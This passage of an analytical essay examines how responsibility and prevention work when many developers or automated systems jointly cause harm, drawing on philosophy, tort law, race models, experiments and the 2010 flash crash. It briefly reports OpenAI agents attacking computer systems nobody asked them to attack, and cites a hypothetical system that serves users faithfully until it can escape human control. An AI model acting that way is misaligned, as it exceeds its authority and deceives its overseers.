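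Braham and van Hees prove a theorem about the limits of careful rules. If a procedure combines several people's choices into one of at least three outcomes, then unless one person can force any outcome, there will be some situation in which either nobody is responsible for some feature of the result, or different people are responsible for different features. They call the second possibility fragmentation. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied among Ben and Alice, both theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

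A single owner of all advanced AI would avoid both responsibility voids and fragmentation, but Braham and van Hees think that clearer responsibility doesn't justify concentrating so much power. They would rather accept fragmentation. It is a much smaller problem than a void because, although nobody is responsible for the whole outcome, investigators can still blame one vendor for omitting a spending limit and a hospital for approving a huge order.

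### Groups that can answer for themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, and so can be responsible for things that none of their members is responsible for. Suppose a company's safety committee may release a model only if the model passes three tests, and the members vote separately on whether it passes each one.

| | Safe from theft? | Hard to misuse? | Under control? | Own conclusion |
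|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | Don't release |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Don't release |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | Don't release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |

The committee releases a model that all three members consider unsafe. Each voted honestly, and Pettit concludes that the members may be blameless while the group is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that a member who saw how the vote was going could have voted "no" on one more test, so the members don't escape responsibility. Duijf and Van De Putte report in *The problem of no hands* that philosophers have not settled whether cases like this contain a responsibility void.

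List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about the options and has control over which one it takes. Companies A, B and C each pass this test, so one can blame A even if every employee of A behaved decently. The three companies together don't pass, because they have no common procedure for making a judgment or a choice. Nor do the fifty vendors, or "the AI industry". The theory therefore helps assign responsibility to a single company but is little help with uncoordinated development. If the three companies gave a joint body the power to bind them, they might become an agent, but then they might also be a unified group in Critch and Russell's sense.

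### Sharing a duty without sharing blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined responsibility among people who don't belong to a common organization. Her main example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) and earlier essays, was clothing made in sweatshops. Factory owners, brands and shoppers all help sustain the system, though many of them break no law and don't wish to hurt anyone. Young argued that everyone who contributes to such a system shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and doesn't imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. She thought people should do more if they have more power, benefit more, have a stronger interest in change or can organize more easily.

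Young's account suits the production web better than the others, since it applies even if every company's conduct looks innocent. It also implies that each of the three companies has to talk to the others as well as decide about its own component. Parfit similarly argues that people who did the best they could, given what everyone else was doing, may still have failed in their duty if they could have persuaded the group to do something better.

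The weakness of Young's view is that nobody can easily tell whether a contributor has done enough. A company could sponsor safety conferences, keep releasing dangerous components and claim to be doing its share. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people who keep neglecting such a duty must at some point deserve blame.

A duty that everyone shares can also fall on the people with the least power. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, note that users have been urged to save energy by being less polite to chatbots, although companies decide how large the models are. They cite research on climate debates in which talk of personal responsibility drew attention away from political solutions. Young's emphasis on power is some protection against this, but only if people remember it when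 they divide up the work.

### How courts deal with several makers

Courts have had to give practical answers because injured people need someone to pay. American law does not clear the three companies of responsibility. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, describes three people who each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road. Together they push it over, though any two of them would have been enough. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes, although none of them would count as one under the "but for" test.

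If several wrongdoers cause one injury, many legal systems make them jointly and severally liable, so each owes the victim the whole amount. Suppose companies A, B and C caused $90 million of damage and a court considers them equally at fault. The victims can collect all $90 million from A, and A can then claim $30 million each from B and C. If C is bankrupt or impossible to trace, the victims still receive everything, and A and B typically split C's share, paying $45 million each.

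A different problem arises if only one maker caused a given injury and nobody can tell which. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued several makers of DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. DES caused cancer and other illnesses in some of their daughters, often decades later. About 200 companies had sold the drug, and Sindell could not find out which had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court ruled that if the companies she sued together had a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove it had not made those pills.

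Suppose a victim's losses are $1 million and the four companies she sues had 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the market. They pay $400,000, $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000, for a total of $900,000. A 1988 California ruling made clear that no company pays for another's share, so the victim goes without the last $100,000. The result is only roughly fair in any one case, because at least three of the four companies didn't make her pills. It is much fairer over a thousand similar cases, because the largest company probably injured about 400 of the women and pays $400 million in all.

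This rule works because every company's pills were equally dangerous. AI models are not equally dangerous, and a careful developer would object to paying the same rate as a reckless one. American courts have mostly refused to apply the rule to asbestos for a similar reason. The antibiotic shortage differs from the pill case because all fifty vendors' agents contributed to the same shortage, so there is no single culprit to find. A court could still divide the damages by share, charging a vendor with 2% of the orders for 2% of the damage, provided that the vendors had done something wrong or the law did not require fault.

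### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Several of its rules concern products with more than one maker:

- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, if the second company put the component in or agreed to its inclusion.
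- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer.
- Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.
- In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it.
- If the victim can't identify a responsible company based in the EU, a distributor can be liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month.

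Courts can also presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. These rules remove many of the obstacles Nissenbaum described. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Group B were a team of volunteers, it would owe nothing for its algorithm, while a company that built the algorithm into a commercial product would be liable for the defect. The victim must also show that some product was defective, which could be difficult if fifty ordering agents all did what their buyers expected.

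A second law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on a company's fault. It would have let courts presume a link between that fault and what the company's AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani treat the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation. The withdrawal mainly affects victims of harms that the product directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination or purely financial loss, who still depend on each country's own law.

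### Paying for a disaster that nobody survives

Liability is supposed to make companies careful before anything goes wrong. But nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of paying them deters no one. The threat is also weak for disasters that some people survive, because a company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a related but much smaller accident occurs. Suppose a misaligned system injures a few people and its developer shuts it down, but the same fault could have killed a million. Ordinary damages would cover only the injuries, so Weil would add punitive damages for the deaths the developer risked.

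Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident of the same kind, the court would have to award $10 billion after that accident for the developer to face the full expected cost in advance. A very large company could pay that. If the system had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the award would have to be $80 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. The method therefore suits large but limited disasters better than extinction, unless the chance of extinction is extremely small.

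US courts could not yet do this in most cases. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, explains that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

Weil also acknowledges that smaller accidents might not precede every catastrophe. In the magazine Noema, he describes a system that understands its situation well enough to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to break free of human control. Another limit is that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil accepts this concern in a discussion of his proposal, so he would tie punitive damages closely to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A post for LawAI, a research institute, adds that courts could not sensibly hold one company responsible on the grounds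 that its progress led rivals to hurry and take less care.

The requirement that prevention would have helped raises the same problem as the case of the three companies. If fifty vendors' agents caused a small shortage that might have been a large one, no single vendor could have done much to reduce either risk, so each could argue that it owed little or nothing in punitive damages. A court could respond by treating the vendors as a group, as courts do with joint and several liability, but it would need a reason to do so when the vendors had no connection to one another.

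Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three other writers who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil has a good case when there is a single developer whose system gives some warning. The other writers' view is more convincing for uncoordinated development, where the danger comes from a combination that no defendant controls.

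### Responsibility and the power to prevent

When many people contribute to a harm, it is usually possible to find someone responsible, unless everyone had good reason to think their conduct harmless. But finding someone responsible doesn't give anyone the power to prevent the harm. Suppose a court announced in advance that companies A, B and C would all be fully liable. Safety requires at least two of the three to hold back, and A would still control only its own component, so the catastrophe could happen even if A obeyed the law perfectly.

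An authority that could stop any two of the companies would solve the problem without needing to know which of them deserved more blame. It could act before the harm, by testing the components together or fining a company that released one without permission. But someone has to create this authority. Parfit observes that a political solution benefits people whether or not they helped create it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. He thought this a small problem in a well-organized democracy, where people can vote for a solution once they understand the danger. It is much harder to solve between countries with no government above them, and his example was the spread of nuclear weapons. If A is American, B is Chinese and C is a group of anonymous volunteers, no existing authority can stop two of them.

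## Whether competitors would stop short of shared ruin

Developers might hold back from causing a catastrophe that would kill them too, even where no authority can stop them. Shulman relies on this motive when he predicts that a few well-advised governments would reach an agreement.

Competitors may have a weaker motive to avoid shared ruin than it seems. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that extinction risks are market failures because a person who pays to reduce them "enjoys no perceptible benefit". A company that holds back bears the full loss from doing so, but its own people are only slightly safer if its competitors carry on.

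### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

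A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

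Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2. At that value, the most capable team possible has a two-point advantage over the least capable, while dropping all precautions is worth one point.

| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
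| Two teams, enmity 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. Suppose two such teams have an enmity of 1 and are both fully safe. If one lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

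A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by skimping on safety, because it will rarely win and so the extra danger will rarely matter to it. The extra speed, however, might let it beat a rival that is also weak. In the two-team case with enmity 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 25%. If both teams happen to be weak, the winner will have chosen a low safety level.

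When every team's capabilities are public, closer races are more dangerous, because the leader gives up just enough safety to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the leader can be completely safe if it is ahead by a full point, but accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it is ahead by a quarter of a point.

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals build trust, share technology or merge.

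The model understates the fear of death, because at an enmity of 1 it treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. Most company directors would presumably much rather see a competitor succeed than die themselves, which puts them nearer the bottom of the enmity scale. That lowers the risk, but two teams that each consider a rival's success 90% as good as their own still run a 5% to 10% risk of disaster if they know how capable they are (the table's third row).

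AI companies now know a good deal about one another because public indexes rank their AI systems soon after release. In this race model, where teams can't make agreements, that knowledge makes racing more dangerous. In reality, companies also need information to check whether others are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust.

### When ruin is worse than losing

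*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more hopeful about states. It starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project is finished. Winning the race would also be dangerous. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic and could destroy even the country that built it. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could still use it to take over their own country and end its freedom.

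They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, in which each side does best by copying the other. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two payoffs the other way around, which doesn't fit their explanation.)

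With these numbers, a state doesn't need much trust in the other to hold back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. But the numbers are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

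Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational state could race to build superintelligence even though doing so might kill everyone. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of human extinction, but that abstaining leaves a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it because 10% is the smaller risk. They would hold back if they thought extinction was more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and expected China to keep control of its system. They would also hold back if they were sure that China was not building superintelligence, so Katzke and Futerman put most of their hope in ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

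A more recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), models how bad ruin would have to be for rivals to choose not to race. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause for safety. A state that races moves faster, but if it finishes first, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control. A state that pauses can still finish first, and if it does, the outcome is safe. For two equal rivals that are both fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give these results.

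| | First state's chance of finishing first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Only the first state races | 82% | 12% |
| Only the first state pauses | 18% | 12% |
| Both race | 50% | 15% |

A state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because its rival will probably finish first. If the winner takes everything, pausing alone is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival has already paused, the ratio only has to be at least 1.6, because pausing too removes the danger completely.

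Both states race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9 without needing an agreement. Between those limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each state believes about the other. Roussel and colleagues also find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier. Doubling the uncertainty in their model lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

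Many people would say that human extinction is far more than 8.9 times as bad as geopolitical victory is good. If leaders agreed, and accepted the 15% estimate, this model implies that self-interest would be enough to make them pause. But a leader may think that the risk is much lower, or that defeat would be nearly as bad as death. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians facing an election may also put short-term goals ahead of their country's long-term interests. They expect that adding more competitors would make a pause less likely, which is a reason to doubt that half a dozen companies would pause voluntarily.

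### Experiments with a common loss

Experimenters can't threaten people with death, so they study shared ruin by letting groups lose real money. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on climate change with thirty groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group's fund reached €120, an equal share of €20 each, its members kept whatever money they had left. If the fund fell short, they risked losing all the money they had left.

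| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target | Average outcome for a student who paid nothing in a failing group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

Students who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 90% risk, reaching the target was in everyone's interest, but half the groups failed, usually by a small amount. Each student would have liked someone else to pay a little more. At a 10% risk, missing the target made financial sense, since a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36.

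These students knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, to keep or contribute. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. The students could announce a target and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

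Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, and about 80% of these avoided the loss. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and almost all of these failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference as long as the students knew the threshold.

The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold weakens each student's incentive to give. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students have given 135 chips, the tenth can save €15 by giving fifteen chips, at a cost of €6. Each student therefore has good reason to give fifteen if they trust the others to do the same. If the threshold is uncertain, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver, who also receives €0.05 from the ordinary payment. Giving a €1 chip thus returns only €0.20 to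 the giver but €2 to the ten students together, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

AI resembles the uncertain version because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, so a developer can always suppose that one more improvement will be safe. Many estimates of the danger are also much closer to Milinski's 10% than to his 90%. But the students in the 10% groups stood to lose only €40, and people should be willing to give up far more to avoid a 10% chance of dying.

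The experiments are probably too optimistic in one respect, because no student could win a prize by letting the group fail. They are too pessimistic in another, because governments and companies can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish those who cheat, while the students had about an hour and no means of enforcement.

Uncertainty seems to help or harm depending on what people are unsure about. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers are more careful when they don't know who is ahead, but students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment gave less when they didn't know where the danger began. AI companies in 2026 are in the worse position on both counts, because they can see roughly how close their rivals are but don't know how close they themselves are to losing control.

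### Ozone and carbon

Critch and Krueger treat the Montreal Protocol as a success of coordination and carbon emissions as a failure. Both involve gases that mix in the air, so every country suffers from what the others release. Many of the same governments negotiated over both.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what the two treaties would cost and bring the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using American estimates from the time. Phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country joined, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases from rich countries, would cost an estimated $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits, even if the other parties complied.

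The United States therefore had a selfish reason to give up the ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country did. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it was well above the upper limit. On the Kyoto estimates, it was below the lower limit, because it would have lost money even if every other country kept the agreement. Later estimates of the harm from climate change are much higher. Companies had also begun to find substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, whereas almost every industry ran on fossil fuels. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a company had little to gain by moving its factories there.

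As with the ozone-destroying chemicals, a small number of companies make the most dangerous AI products, and a few countries control essential supplies. As with fossil fuels, a large part of the economy wants what these companies sell, and a less capable model is often a poor substitute. Neither treaty had to address competition to be first, since a country that kept making ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, could not have used them to dominate the others.

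Governments could also measure the damage to the ozone layer, while the estimated benefit of slowing AI depends on a disputed probability of catastrophe. If that probability is high enough, slowing down alone would make sense, as giving up ozone-depleting spray cans did. If it is low, slowing AI is more like cutting carbon emissions, and companies and countries will wait for one another to act first.

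### Anthropic slows down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan with three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little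 damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable group could do a great deal. Roussel and colleagues would expect such warnings to make a pause more likely, since they increase the harm that leaders expect from losing control.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

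On November 30, Anthropic went further and announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. It calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly half of the 93-day lag that Raschka found for the best open-weight model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment.

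The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will buy very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that holding up one training run by 42 days will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because the company's research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

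A study of waiting periods using the group's model helps explain why so little remains. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would spend the wait using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

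| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply again each time a new model arrives. Gould and Bostock got similar results for superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped in September would greatly reduce the risk.

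The two-to-three-day estimate is good evidence that a company can't gain much time by delaying one part of its work. It does not cover a halt to all of a company's research, or a delay that every company adopts. It also leaves out what Anthropic mainly wanted from the six weeks, which was better security. If that security keeps someone from stealing the next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. All of these estimates depend on a model of a process that has no precedent. In November, before the announcement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, earlier than any of them had expected in August. If they are right, rivals have little time left to learn to trust one another.

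### Whether others follow

Amodei's case for acting alone depends on other companies imitating the one that acts, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Restraint could then put a company at less of a disadvantage, since it would lose some speed but gain staff.

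Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a six-week delay doesn't have to cause panic among shareholders.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to have the most force, which encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. Amodei admits a tension, because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Rivals are also more likely to copy a practice that doesn't slow them down, such as admitting outside evaluators, than a long delay that would lose them time.

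If the US slowed down alone, it might lose less of its lead over China than the simple models suggest. Roussel and colleagues treat the gap between two rivals as fixed, so a leader that pauses lets the other side catch up at full speed. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, because they train their AI models partly on the output of American ones, and some may steal American algorithms or weights. If the American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. This effect would last only while the Chinese companies were behind, and it would not help if they could keep improving on their own.

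Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

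That is close to what Katzke and Futerman call a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly promises to hold back if the other does. Anthropic's delay was unconditional, so its rivals could benefit from it without doing anything in return. A conditional promise would give them a reason to hold back too, but only if they believed it.

The US and Chinese governments have made only a small start on cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't commit them to slow down.

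### Agreeing on a limit

OpenAI responded to the problem of acting alone by proposing shared limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all developers promise not to cross them until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One measurement would be perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely possibilities. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable.

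The proposal addresses the weakness that Barrett and Dannenberg found. Developers who can't agree on where the danger begins could still agree on a numerical limit, and each could see whether the others had kept to it.

However, the number has to measure the right thing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki had raised himself. Scores are hard to compare between companies, are not closely connected to tests of what a model can do, and miss improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They consider a simple version of the limit worthwhile, but less useful than other ways of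 slowing down.

A limit on perplexity might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at set tasks. Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, so companies could keep making their models more powerful without breaking the limit.

Companies would also have to let one another see their scores. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, publishing these scores would make a race more dangerous by showing each company exactly how close the others are. But the companies would need the same scores to enforce any agreement they reached.

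Even with a better yardstick, developers would face different incentives from the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The students lost €15 each if they missed the threshold, so they had a reason to take it seriously. A developer that crosses an agreed line may suffer nothing, because the line is only a guess about where the danger lies, and it may gain an advantage. The other developers could threaten to resume work themselves as a penalty, but carrying out the threat would restart the race. A government could fine the developer or cut off its supply of chips without adding to the danger, as long as the developer was within its reach.

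## Whether well-behaved systems can cause a catastrophe together

A limit on each developer's models would not help much against a danger that appears only when many systems interact. Critch and Kulveit think such a danger could remain even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, while Christiano, Shulman and Davidson doubt that it would be large. Nobody can test this at full scale, but automated systems with different owners have traded and set prices for years, and researchers have studied some of the results closely.

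### The flash crash, minute by minute

The usual real-world example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which Critch and Krueger cite, as do Critch and Russell. The staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day.

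| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | The Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up. The price fell about 3%. |
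| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Offers to buy were below 1% of their level that morning. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. |
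| About 3:00 | Most prices were back to normal. |

The fund was trying to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. Its program was set to sell, at any price, 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute. If the market had traded 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target for the next would be 4,500. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 9,000, although nobody had become any more willing to keep the contracts. The program finished in about twenty minutes. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

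The fast traders seem to have behaved normally. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied more than 15,000 E-mini accounts over four days and classified sixteen of the most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these sixteen never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Their holdings also changed with the price in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. They had been unwilling to hold many contracts even before the crash, and on May 6 one trader wanted to sell 75,000. This is good evidence that a rule that works on ordinary days can help cause a crash without anyone changing it. The official report doesn't independently confirm this, though, because it drew partly on an early version of the same research.

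The trouble in individual shares is an even clearer example of harm from interaction. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong. This was sensible for any one firm, but so many stopped or cut back that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at the best available price were then filled at placeholder bids of a penny, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

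The exchange's five-second pause, by contrast, applied to everyone trading E-minis at once, and prices stopped falling. This kind of precaution apparently helped when one authority imposed it on a whole market but did harm when many firms took it separately.

### The fund and the spoofer

The crash had at least one obvious suspect, the seller, which officials identified as the Kansas company Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed chose its settings, much as the vendor in the antibiotic example chose the spending limits. If the fund had spread its sale over five hours, as it had before, the crash would probably not have happened that afternoon.

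A second suspect appeared in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. Sarao had practiced spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In the US Department of Justice's *PLEA AGREEMENT* (2016), he admitted to running a spoofing program about fourteen times on the day of the crash. While it ran, its orders averaged over 20% of all offers to sell E-minis. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and one count of spoofing, but the spoofing count concerned a day in March 2014, and the facts he admitted do not include causing the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

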